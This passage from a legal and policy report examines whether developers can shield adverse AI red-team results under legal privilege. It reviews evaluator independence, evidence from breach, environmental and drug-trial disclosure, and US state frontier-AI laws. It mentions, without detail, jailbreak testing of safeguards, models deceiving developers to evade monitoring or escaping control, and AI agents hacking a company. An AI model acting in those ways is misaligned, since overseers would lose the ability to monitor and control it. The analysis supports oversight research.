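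AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for advanced AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require assessors to see more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. To protect independence, they propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop developers from seeking out lenient assessors, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors.

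E's 300 attempts would fall near the bottom of this scale, because they test one set of safeguards using whatever access D provides. Privilege also limits the level any other evaluator could reach. If D can withhold every test that L ordered, an embedded evaluator cannot rule out that D is concealing one with adverse results. For any evaluator to reach the top level, D would have to disclose at least that its privileged tests exist, and probably their results.

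More access does not always improve an evaluation, though. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of test while varying the evaluator's access to the model's inner workings, the number of queries and the computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more for measuring unfair treatment of groups, whereas inner access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. Some outside evaluators could therefore work separately from the developer and ask for more queries instead. The study did not cover tests of safeguards, but an attacker works through the same inputs and outputs as any other user, so E might well gain more from extra attempts than from working at D's offices.

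### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. SecureBio, the nonprofit that tests AI models' biological abilities, accepts money from companies only to cover the costs of some assessments. The money never depends on the results, and SecureBio discloses whether it received any. It chooses its methods and controls its analysis. Developers may flag confidential information before publication but may not remove a result because it is unfavourable.

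SecureBio also protects its tests from the companies whose models it evaluates. It keeps some questions entirely private and compares a model's performance on these with that on the rest. It bars developers from training on any of its questions and gives them only summary scores, so they cannot tune a model to particular tasks. When publication is appropriate, it issues its own report alongside the developer's.

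These are good rules, but SecureBio may not have the power to enforce them. Under Anthropic's three levels of access, SecureBio must get Anthropic's approval before publishing its current work. If Anthropic refused, SecureBio could stop working with it, but might still have to leave the finding unpublished.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The letter sets five minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

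- Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. AI developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
- Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and should be able to speak freely to the developer's board. Redactions should be limited in time and purpose.
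- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators should have funding that survives a dispute.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the developer's own highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Existing arrangements fall short of these conditions in different ways. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, belongs to Accenture, which does a great deal of business with Anthropic. Faculty would fail the first condition if that condition covered parent companies.

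The conditions do not mention legal privilege but would be hard to reconcile with it. The letter permits redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Fear of being sued is not on that list, so D could not remove the 6% figure for that reason. Meeting the access condition could also waive the privilege over L's memo, because an outside evaluator would be given everything a senior employee can see. To be workable, the letter would need an exception that covered real legal advice but not test results.

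The signatories have an interest too, since some of them work for organisations that would do the evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) goes further in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, arguing that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among all three. His test, borrowed from METR's own conflict policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less after learning the details. These ties do not show that any donor influenced a finding, and METR's reports on Anthropic and OpenAI count against that suspicion. But replacing fees with donations clearly doesn't settle whether an evaluator is independent.

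### Pooled funding

Developers could loosen these ties by paying into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. D would contribute according to its revenue or the size of its models, regardless of who tested it or what they found. Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example of shared inspection, in which more than 20 German entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the safety-testing organisations now known as TÜV.

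Such a fund would help most with selection and payment. E would no longer lose income by displeasing D, and D could not pick a lenient evaluator. The fund could also pay for re-checks, which no single developer has much reason to buy.

But pooling money does not by itself make research independent. American cigarette makers jointly funded the Council for Tobacco Research, and their lawyers still chose its "special projects". A fund for AI evaluations would need a governing board that developers could not control, contributions that they could not withdraw after a bad report, and probably a rule against appointing people who hold shares in AI companies. If membership were voluntary, D could leave or threaten to, and developers that never joined would save money while their competitors paid for public scrutiny. Compulsory membership would solve this but would require a law.

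The fund would also have to set prices and priorities. Gujarat could pay a fixed fee because its factory inspections were much alike. But a few days of attacking a chatbot costs far less than four months of work in a developer's offices, so a board that paid the same for both would get mostly cheap tests. Donors could share the cost, but Bak-Coleman's objection would then apply to them.

A fund would not control access to the model. D could accept the fund's chosen evaluator but give it only four days with the model. The fund could publish that limit and refuse to endorse the result, which would give the evaluator some of the leverage that financial auditors have.

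A developer could not easily combine this arrangement with privilege. The evaluator would work for the fund rather than for the developer's lawyer, so the developer would have little basis for a *Kovel* claim. The developer could still order a separate test through its lawyer for legal advice, but it could no longer choose which of the two results the public saw.

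## Whether secrecy leads to more testing

The main argument for protecting adverse findings is that without protection there would be fewer of them. A developer that expects its test results to turn up in court may decide not to test, and then nobody learns about the weakness, including the developer. This candour argument has four premises:

1. Developers test less, or write less down, when other people can use the results against them.
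2. Legal protection reduces that fear.
3. The extra testing leads developers to repair their models and safeguards.
4. The repairs are worth more than what courts, regulators and the public lose by not seeing the results.

Some invented figures show how the argument could be right. Suppose D suspects a weakness in its safeguards. It estimates a 5% chance of a serious attack if the weakness remains and a 1% chance if D repairs it, and expects to pay $100 million in damages after an attack. If a report shows that D knew about the weakness and did nothing, the damages double. The repair is equally likely to cost $1 million or $20 million, and D can't tell which without testing.

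If D does not test, its expected loss is $5 million. If it tests and the repair is cheap, D makes the repair, for a total expected cost of $2 million. If the repair is expensive, D would rather leave the weakness alone, but the report has now raised its expected damages to $10 million. The average of the two outcomes is $6 million, so D is better off not testing. If the report is privileged, leaving the weakness alone costs $5 million and the average falls to $3.5 million, so D tests and, half the time, makes a repair that it would not otherwise have made.

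The conclusion reverses if the expensive repair costs $6 million instead of $20 million. D will then test even without privilege, and it will make the repair whether it is cheap or expensive, because ignoring a warning on file would cost it more. With privilege, D still tests but makes only the cheap repair. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) separates the same two incentives, one to look for violations and one to correct them, and proposes making fines depend on how hard a company had looked. In the first example, if D also owed double damages for failing to look, not testing would cost it $10 million, and it would test without privilege.

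Whether privilege helps therefore depends on how companies actually behave, and the evidence on that comes from other industries.

### After a data breach

The clearest evidence that fear of disclosure changes behaviour comes from companies that hackers have attacked. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews conducted between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. One lawyer changed practice after the 2020 ruling that made Capital One hand over its breach report, and the share of that lawyer's cases that produced a written report fell from about three quarters to a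 quarter or less.

The worst findings were the least likely to be written down. Several lawyers said they would probably not ask for a report if the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. One lawyer kept recommendations out of reports because a client might carry out three of nine and then suffer an attack that one of the other six would have stopped. In the example above, D also feared that a record would show it had ignored a warning.

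Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that the lack of written recommendations made repairs harder. One pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client who needs to block them. Security staff also had no document to show managers when asking for money, and companies had no record to measure their progress against a year later. Many of the lawyers thought spoken recommendations were enough, although some disagreed.

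Other companies learned less too. Insurers, who could compare breaches across many clients, almost never received anything in writing. An insurance broker described lawyers who presented their findings on slides and would not let insurers photograph the slides. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter's company rebuilt how it priced that risk, relying on the underwriter's own understanding because it had so little real data. A regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because usually nobody had written one.

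These interviews strongly support the claim that companies write less when they fear disclosure, but give weaker support for privilege as the solution, because the lawyers did much of the damage while trying to qualify for it. To improve their chances in court, they kept the findings within a small group, hired investigators who did not know the client's systems, and sat in on conversations between engineers. A more certain privilege might make these precautions unnecessary. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a privilege that would cover a company's response to a breach whether or not it hired a lawyer, and would still apply if the company shared the report with insurers and regulators. In exchange, companies would have to disclose standardised evidence about the breach.

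Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that the study has limits. Interviews cannot show how common a practice is or prove what causes it. The lawyers may also exaggerate the danger of disclosure, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit and a focus on confidentiality keeps them in charge of the response. But the investigators, who had no such interest in describing their own reports as rare, described the same practice.

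### Tests before anything has gone wrong

E tests D's model before release and before any attack, so the closest comparison in cybersecurity is a routine security check. The study found much less evidence that fear of disclosure matters for these checks. Courts rarely protect them. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits done in the two years before its 2015 breach, a judge treated them as normal business even though lawyers had supervised them. Most of the people interviewed thought the danger that companies would avoid routine tests, as the candour argument implies, was more theoretical than real, because the benefit of finding a weakness early far outweighs the small risk that the report will later hurt the company.

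A few lawyers disagreed, and some admitted to editing the results. They removed dramatic language and red warning labels, which they thought security firms used to sell more work. One lawyer told the security firm to leave a "terrible" assessment as a draft. Another said clients never received particularly negative reports.

Schwarcz and colleagues regard these as isolated examples and would not extend their proposed privilege to tests done before a breach. They may be underestimating the problem. A company can run as many tests as before and still learn less from them if its lawyers soften the worst results. If L persuaded E to describe the 6% as "some residual risk", D would still have run its test, but the engineer reading the report might not realise that the safeguards had failed to meet D's own limit.

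The interviews also cast doubt on law firms' advice that AI developers run separate legal and business tests. None of the lawyers interviewed ran two investigations primarily to protect privilege, because they thought it too expensive and unnecessary. AI developers may have more money or be more careful. But if they also avoid the expense, the privileged test will often be the only one, and the engineers will have to work with only what the lawyers let them see.

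### Environmental audits

American environmental law has come closest to testing the candour argument on a large scale. In the 1980s, companies that audited their own plants for violations worried that they were collecting evidence for prosecutors. Many states, beginning with Oregon in 1993, passed laws to encourage these environmental audits. Hester (2022), in *Privilege by Design*, counts 27 states with such statutes, though some later repealed them or let them expire.

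The laws offered two kinds of protection. Audit privilege kept the contents of an audit out of legal proceedings, which let a company keep quiet about a violation. Immunity spared a company some or all of the penalties for violations that it found and reported. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed both kinds of state law but offered its own reduced penalties. Companies that found, reported and corrected a violation could avoid the part of the fine that reflected how serious the violation was, though the EPA could still recover the money they had saved by breaking the law.

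The largest survey found no sign that the state laws led to more auditing. In 1998, the National Conference of State Legislatures published responses from 988 manufacturing plants in more than 30 states. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, give the main figures:

| Plants in states with | Auditing four years earlier | Auditing at the time of the survey | Auditing plants that had ever reported a violation found in an audit |
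|---|---|---|---|
| a privilege and immunity law | 74% | 78% | 28% |
| a policy but no law | 76% | 82% | 29% |
| neither | 73% | 80% | 29% |

The differences between the groups of states were not statistically significant. Of the plants that knew about their state's audit law, 62% said it had made no difference to their audit programme. Plants audited mainly to measure their compliance and to fix violations before an inspector found them.

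The survey counted audits but did not measure how thorough or frank they were. It also did not separate privilege from immunity, and only 41% of the plants contacted responded. These are better objections than the EPA's involvement. Stoner and Miller worked for the agency, which had paid for the survey and opposed the laws, but the EPA did not write the questions or the report.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt that protection reduces fear. Among plants that did not audit, 47% of those in states with an audit law cited the worry that regulators might obtain the report and use it against them, compared with 36% in states that had only a policy. The groups were small, since most plants did audit, and states may have passed laws because local companies were already worried. But companies also had good reason to stay nervous even if a state promised not to use their audits, because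 the EPA had made no such promise. Hester has worked on disputes in which the EPA tried to obtain audits that state law protected. He also cites a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, in which 12% of firms said regulators had used voluntarily provided audit results against them.

Two later studies separated the effects of privilege and immunity and reached opposite conclusions about privilege. Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, studied plants owned by S&P 500 companies. The state laws had no significant effect on whether the plants audited themselves. Plants that did audit were more likely to comply with the Clean Air Act, which supports the premise that testing leads to repairs. But privilege was associated with worse compliance, while immunity had no significant effect. The result for privilege is consistent with plants finding problems but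 feeling less pressure to fix them.

*Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013) found the reverse. It compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and concluded that privilege reduced toxic pollution, whereas broad immunity increased it. Their 2008 working paper, *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, calculated the effects in two ways. In the first, emissions were 8.1% lower with privilege and 4.5% higher with complete immunity. In the second, they were 15.7% lower and 11.7% higher. The estimates imply that a state with both protections would have had emissions about 4% lower than a state with neither. More limited reductions in penalties also seemed to lower emissions, but that result was less certain.

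Both studies could be right, because compliance and pollution need not change together. A plant can break a reporting rule without emitting anything, or emit a great deal within the law. Guerrero and Innes also have the advantage of following the same industries before and after the laws changed.

Their explanation is less convincing. They think privilege reduced pollution by encouraging companies to audit, but they did not measure auditing, and the two studies that measured it found no increase. The effects of privilege and immunity were also hard to separate, because 20 of the 22 states with complete immunity also had privilege, and only four states had privilege alone. If something else reduced pollution in those few states, such as the closure of older plants, they could have wrongly attributed the reduction to privilege.

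The evidence that reduced penalties encourage companies to report violations is somewhat better, although most reports concern minor matters. In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties to any that audited themselves and warning that inspections would follow the next year. Twelve reported violations and paid no penalties for them. There was no comparison group, so we cannot separate the effect of the offer from that of the warning. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those that regulators found. According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, more than 90% of the self-reported violations concerned reporting and record-keeping.

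Reduced penalties also create very different incentives from a privileged commission. If D could lower its penalty by telling a regulator about the 6% and repairing the safeguards, it would have a reason to disclose, whereas privilege gives it a reason to keep quiet.

### The self-critical analysis privilege

Some American judges have accepted the candour argument without requiring a lawyer's involvement, by recognising a privilege for self-critical analysis that protects an organisation's frank review of its own failings. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the plaintiff in a malpractice case see the minutes of hospital staff meetings about improving patient care. The court reasoned that such reviews improve treatment for everyone, and that doctors would not criticise their colleagues candidly if a patient's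 lawyer could later read the criticism. It also thought later opinions about a treatment were irrelevant to whether it had been negligent. Most states have since passed laws protecting such reviews, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

A company claiming the privilege usually must show that it was examining itself critically, that the public has a strong interest in such examinations, and that disclosure would discourage them. It must also have kept the document confidential. E's report might satisfy these requirements if a judge believed D would stop testing without the privilege.

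The Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992) makes that very difficult in federal courts in California. Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back slipping on the deck in December 1988. He blamed oil leaking from a defective roller chock, which keeps mooring lines from rubbing against the ship. The ship's safety committee had discussed the leak in 1987. The company gave Dowling heavily redacted excerpts from the minutes of four meetings and claimed the privilege for the rest. The trial judge upheld the claim, the company's witnesses avoided questions about how the committee worked, and a jury found that the company had not been negligent.

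The appeals court ordered a new trial. It held that the privilege, if it exists, could not protect voluntary, routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. Companies have strong reasons to conduct these reviews anyway, since an accident brings lawsuits and a bad reputation. The judges noted that car makers had kept testing their vehicles even after an internal memo on the costs of safety exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages. They called it "perverse" to assume that fear of lawsuits would discourage reviews meant to prevent them.

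The court did see a case for protecting investigations after an accident. It reasoned that once the harm has happened, a candid account of its causes can only weaken the company's position in court, whereas a candid investigation beforehand can prevent the lawsuit. The interviews about data breaches fit this distinction well, although the judges relied on general reasoning and had no such evidence.

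The court's reasoning is strongest if repairs are affordable. If D could fix the safeguards for $1 million, it would be foolish to avoid a test that might save it $100 million. But the court said little about dangers that are too expensive to remove, which are the ones a company may prefer not to know about. Finding a danger also does not guarantee a repair. If Dowling's account was right, the committee had known about the leak for roughly a year when he fell.

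Other federal courts have been more willing to protect such reports. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes *Tice v. American Airlines*, in which a court protected safety reports that the airline had commissioned from outside consultants. The consultants' position resembles E's. But the plaintiffs in *Tice* were suing over forced retirement, which they said was age discrimination, and wanted the reports to show that the airline's safety policy was a pretext. A hospital suing D after an attack would need E's report to prove what D knew about the weakness that had harmed the hospital.

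D's test is a routine review before any accident, so under *Dowling* the self-critical analysis privilege would not protect it. D would have a stronger claim to protection if it were investigating an attack that had already happened.

### Hospital safety reports

Congress gave hospitals a more limited protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can report errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, which collects such reports from many hospitals and looks for common causes. The reports and the organisation's analyses are privileged and confidential, and sharing them in ways the Act permits does not waive the privilege. One hospital can therefore learn from another's mistake without exposing either to a lawsuit over the report.

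The Act does not protect medical charts, billing records and other information that exists separately from the reporting system. These stay available to patients and courts, even if the hospital also sends a copy to the safety organisation. Hospitals must still make any reports that other laws require, and a judge can release protected material in some criminal cases.

Under an equivalent law for AI, D could send an analysis of its safeguard failure to a common safety body, which could warn other developers about the same kind of attack. The test logs would remain open to discovery if D kept them for its own release decision. L's arrangement instead gives D an incentive to protect the logs as well and to avoid warning anyone, because a warning risks losing the privilege.

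It is less clear how much the Act has improved safety. In 2019 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that only 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, although the protection was available to all of them. Nearly all of the hospitals that did so considered it valuable, and 80% said the organisation's feedback had helped to prevent future harm. These are the hospitals' own opinions, with no comparison to show what would have happened without the privilege.

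Most of the Act's reports also concern something that has already gone wrong, so they are better evidence of how D might investigate an attack than of whether it would test a model before release.

### When the party that paid for a test decides on publication

Even if secrecy led to more tests, it might leave the public less accurately informed, because a developer that can keep any result private will tend to publish the good ones. The best-known measurement of this effect comes from medicine.

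*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. Drug companies had registered these trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and sent it the results, so the researchers could compare what the regulator saw with what doctors could read in journals.

The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made the results look positive, and three were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective on average than the full data did.

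Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the bad results or the journals had rejected them, but the effect on doctors was the same either way. Nobody had to invent data to create the distortion, and the 11 trials that looked positive are as worrying as the missing ones.

Turner's group could discover the missing trials only because the FDA had records of them all. If L commissions a test and D keeps the result private, L, D and E may be the only ones with a record of it. Outsiders would then see only published results, like a doctor who had only the journals.

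New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools each year for racial and gender bias, and to post a summary of the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to job applicants.

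The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law. Employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software, and an employer that uses no covered software has nothing to post. An outsider cannot tell that employer from one hiding a bad result, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Nearly all the posted audits reported selection ratios above 0.8. Auditors calculate this ratio by dividing the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often, and lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers may have stopped using the worst ones, which would be a success for the law. But employers may also have been selective about which audits they posted. Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in the system for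 *Auditing Work* (2024), and auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then, after taking legal advice, did not post it.

Nobody knows how many audits stayed private, so the interviews cannot show how far this explains the good results. They do show that a legal duty to publish may achieve little if the company decides whether the duty applies. Local Law 144 gave employers a reason to test but left them some choice over what applicants would see.

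The antidepressant trials and hiring audits show that the public can get a distorted picture even without fraud like that behind the tobacco companies' lawyer-directed research.

### Whether the gain exceeds the loss

In the environmental survey, 80% of plants in states with neither an audit law nor a policy were already auditing. Privilege could have persuaded at most the remaining 20% to begin, but it would also have covered the audits of the other 80%. Privilege would be worthwhile only if the new audits, and any improvement in the old ones, prevented more harm than outsiders could have prevented by reading the existing audits.

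Leading AI developers are probably closer to the 80%. They test their models before release, they use safety as a selling point, and several have pledged to work with outside evaluators. They also have no good way to find out whether their safeguards work except by attacking them. Privilege would therefore add few new tests at these companies, though it might persuade some of them to look harder for problems. If D knew that nobody could use the results in court, it might let E spend three months on an attack instead of three days, or ask about a danger it had been avoiding. The surveys of auditing could not detect such a change.

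The candour argument is most plausible for smaller developers, because a company with little money and no safety team might test only if it could keep the results private. But such a company would also be less able to pay a law firm to commission the test, so the existing form of privilege helps it least.

The losses are hard to measure too. Hester argues that state audit privileges, after years in use, have not weakened enforcement or the public's access to environmental information. He admits, however, that the same argument applies to the EPA's refusal to grant a privilege, which has not visibly discouraged auditing. For an individual plaintiff, the loss can be decisive. Dowling lost his first trial without the minutes that might have shown how the company dealt with known hazards.

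Secrecy about AI flaws also puts other companies at greater risk than secrecy in most of these other cases. A method that gets past D's safeguards may also work on other developers' models, whereas a leak at one factory does not usually occur at the factory next door. Hiding E's report can therefore leave many companies exposed to an attack that one of them already understands. D could warn the other developers confidentially without publishing the prompts.

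No published study appears to have tested the candour argument on frontier AI developers. Such a study would be difficult, because the tests that matter most would be the ones developers kept private. Researchers could still promise evaluators anonymity and ask them how often lawyers commission their work, and whether they write less when lawyers do. Researchers could also compare the number and length of reports before and after an important privilege ruling, as the lawyers in the breach study did informally with their own cases.

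Until someone does this, the evidence supports a narrower protection than the one L offers D. Companies write less after an incident when they fear a lawsuit, and a safe way to share the lessons could help them and others. The case for keeping routine pre-release results secret is much weaker. Companies in other industries have kept running such tests without reliable protection, and the two best studies of audit privilege disagree about whether it makes companies behave better or worse. None of the evidence shows that D would have refused to test its safeguards if it had known that a regulator or court could see the 6%.

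## What the law now requires developers to disclose

No American law requires an AI developer to disclose every adverse finding. Existing laws require developers to provide summaries of certain risk assessments, report serious incidents, and be honest in whatever else they say. A result like E's can fall outside all of these duties even if D never claims privilege.

### Three state laws in nearly the same words

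California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois followed in July 2026 and went further than the other two by requiring yearly independent audits. These audits begin in 2028.

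All three laws apply to "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Because the first threshold measures the computing used in training rather than the model's abilities, a dangerous model trained with less computing can fall outside all three laws. We assume D and its model exceed both thresholds.

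D must then publish and follow a framework, a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Whenever D releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. In the report, D must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, give their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

The table compares these laws with the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.

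| Law | What triggers disclosure | Who receives it | What the developer may redact | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A release, a serious incident, or an assessment of risks from internal use | The public for releases, the Office of Emergency Services for the rest | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law requires it to withhold | Not mentioned |
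| New York RAISE Act | The same | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same | Not mentioned |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a yearly audit | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | The same | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A release, a serious incident, or a request from the European Commission | The Commission's AI Office, with a summary for the public where needed | In the public summary, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Left to general EU law |

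The American summaries can be very short. None of the three laws requires developers to report a failure rate, so D could write only that outside testing found weaknesses and that D later addressed them.

When a model already on the market is tested, the developer does not have to publish a transparency report until its next release. In August 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute reported on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model from the previous year. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the institute gave Google a confidential report, and the public learned how the test worked but not how the model scored.

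### Which dangers the state laws cover

The transparency reports cover only "catastrophic risk". In all three laws, this means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight".

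E tested whether users could get working instructions for attacks on computer networks. A person who follows such instructions is carrying out the attack, so the model is not acting without human oversight. On the natural reading, E's test is therefore not an assessment of catastrophic risk, even if a criminal gang could use the instructions to do $1 billion of damage. D could leave the 6% out of its transparency report in all three states without mentioning privilege.

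D's 2% limit may have the same problem. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, but the laws define a framework as the developer's protocols for catastrophic risks. So D could argue that a limit on ordinary computer crime isn't legally part of its framework, even if both appear in the same document.

The analysis would change if the 18 successful prompts had made the model plan and carry out attacks by itself, or if E had been testing for a different danger. Suppose E had instead asked the model for expert help with a biological weapon, a danger the laws clearly address, and 18 of 300 attempts had succeeded.

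### Whether a lawyer's test belongs in the report

The transparency report covers assessments "conducted pursuant to" the developer's own framework. If D's framework promises an outside test before every release and E ran the only one, E's test belongs in the report regardless of who signed the engagement letter.

D is in a better position if it follows law firms' advice to run two separate tests. It could name one evaluator's test in its framework and have L order a second test for legal advice. The second test would arguably not be "pursuant to" the framework, so D could leave it out of its disclosures. An attorney general could reasonably reply that any test of whether the model meets the framework's limit is in substance a test under the framework. But D writes the framework and can define in advance which tests count.

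A less prominent duty, which has no such limit, requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, by default every three months. If L ordered a test of whether D's model could escape monitoring while D's engineers were using it, this duty would apply whether or not the framework mentioned the test. The summaries go to officials in confidence, and all three states exempt them from public-records requests.

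### Whether privilege excuses a developer from reporting

Privilege does not cover facts, so a duty to report a fact usually still applies even if the document recording it is privileged. For example, a taxpayer must declare income even if she first described it in a letter to her lawyer.

This principle is easy to apply to incident reports. California requires the report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. D can write the report from what its engineers know and keep L's memo about the incident private.

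Transparency reports are a harder case because they must include the results of assessments, which exist only because somebody ran a test. D could argue that summarising E's report would reveal a privileged communication, and cite the Workday ruling that protected lawyers' test data. The statutes do not expressly override privilege, and American courts are reluctant to find that a law has done so by implication.

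D should still lose if the test was done under the framework. D could hardly have intended the result to stay confidential, because it knew from the start that it would have to publish a summary. Some courts reason the same way about information that a client gives a lawyer to put on a tax return. D could keep L's advice private, and probably much of E's explanation, but it would have to disclose the substance of the result. The question would not arise for a separate test outside the framework, because the law would not require D to disclose the result.

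The redaction rules also give D little help. D may redact what is "necessary" to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Privilege is not on this list. D could argue that privilege falls under compliance with another law, but privilege allows a client to withhold information and does not require it to, so D would break no law by publishing. D could properly withhold the 18 prompts on public-safety grounds.

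If D redacts information from a required document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the original for five years. This partly closes the gap in the duty to preserve evidence, which may leave a developer free to delete a bad result before anyone expects a lawsuit. But the requirement covers only information that D included and then redacted. If D never mentions E's test in the report, these laws do not require D to keep the result.

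### Incident reports

A test result almost never counts as a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over the model, if any of these injures or kills someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this clearly increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but all three states shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

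The definition also excludes some alarming events. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's reporting duty did not apply when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. If a criminal used D's model to attack a hospital, D would probably not have to report that either, unless the harm was enormous and the model acted largely by itself.

New York could extend its rules without a new statute. The amended text lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency (New York State Senate, 2026). The office could perhaps use this power to require developers to report failed safeguard tests, whoever ordered them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final Act left out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

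### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer in Illinois to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028. Although the developer chooses the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as confirming "compliance with their own standards". If a developer had set its limit at 10%, a 6% failure rate would pass.

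The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what D has published. D may require the auditor to read documents on D's premises and may forbid copies and notes, but these powers do not let D choose what to show. But the Act doesn't say whether the auditor can see privileged documents. D would argue that general words about access do not override privilege, and that showing E's report to an auditor could waive the privilege. The auditor would answer that it cannot tell whether D summarised every assessment under its framework without knowing which assessments D carried out.

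A list of L's tests, with their dates and subjects, would be a sensible compromise. It would contain little more than a privilege log does, and the auditor could use it to ask why a test of the framework's own limit was missing from the transparency report. If D refused to provide even this list, the auditor could say so in its report, which must describe the information it reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, D must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law is unclear about whether officials may read the unredacted report. D must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and the version they can access on request is also redacted. But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected them to have some.

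### Texas and Colorado

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, creates no general duty to publish test results. It mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting people to commit crimes, so a company would not violate it if a safeguard failed by accident. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand that a company describe how it measures its system's performance and what limitations it knows about.

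Like privilege, the Texas law encourages testing, but it does so by giving a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial testing or red teaming. To use that defence, the company would have to show the court its test. If L had ordered the test, D could lose the privilege by relying on it.

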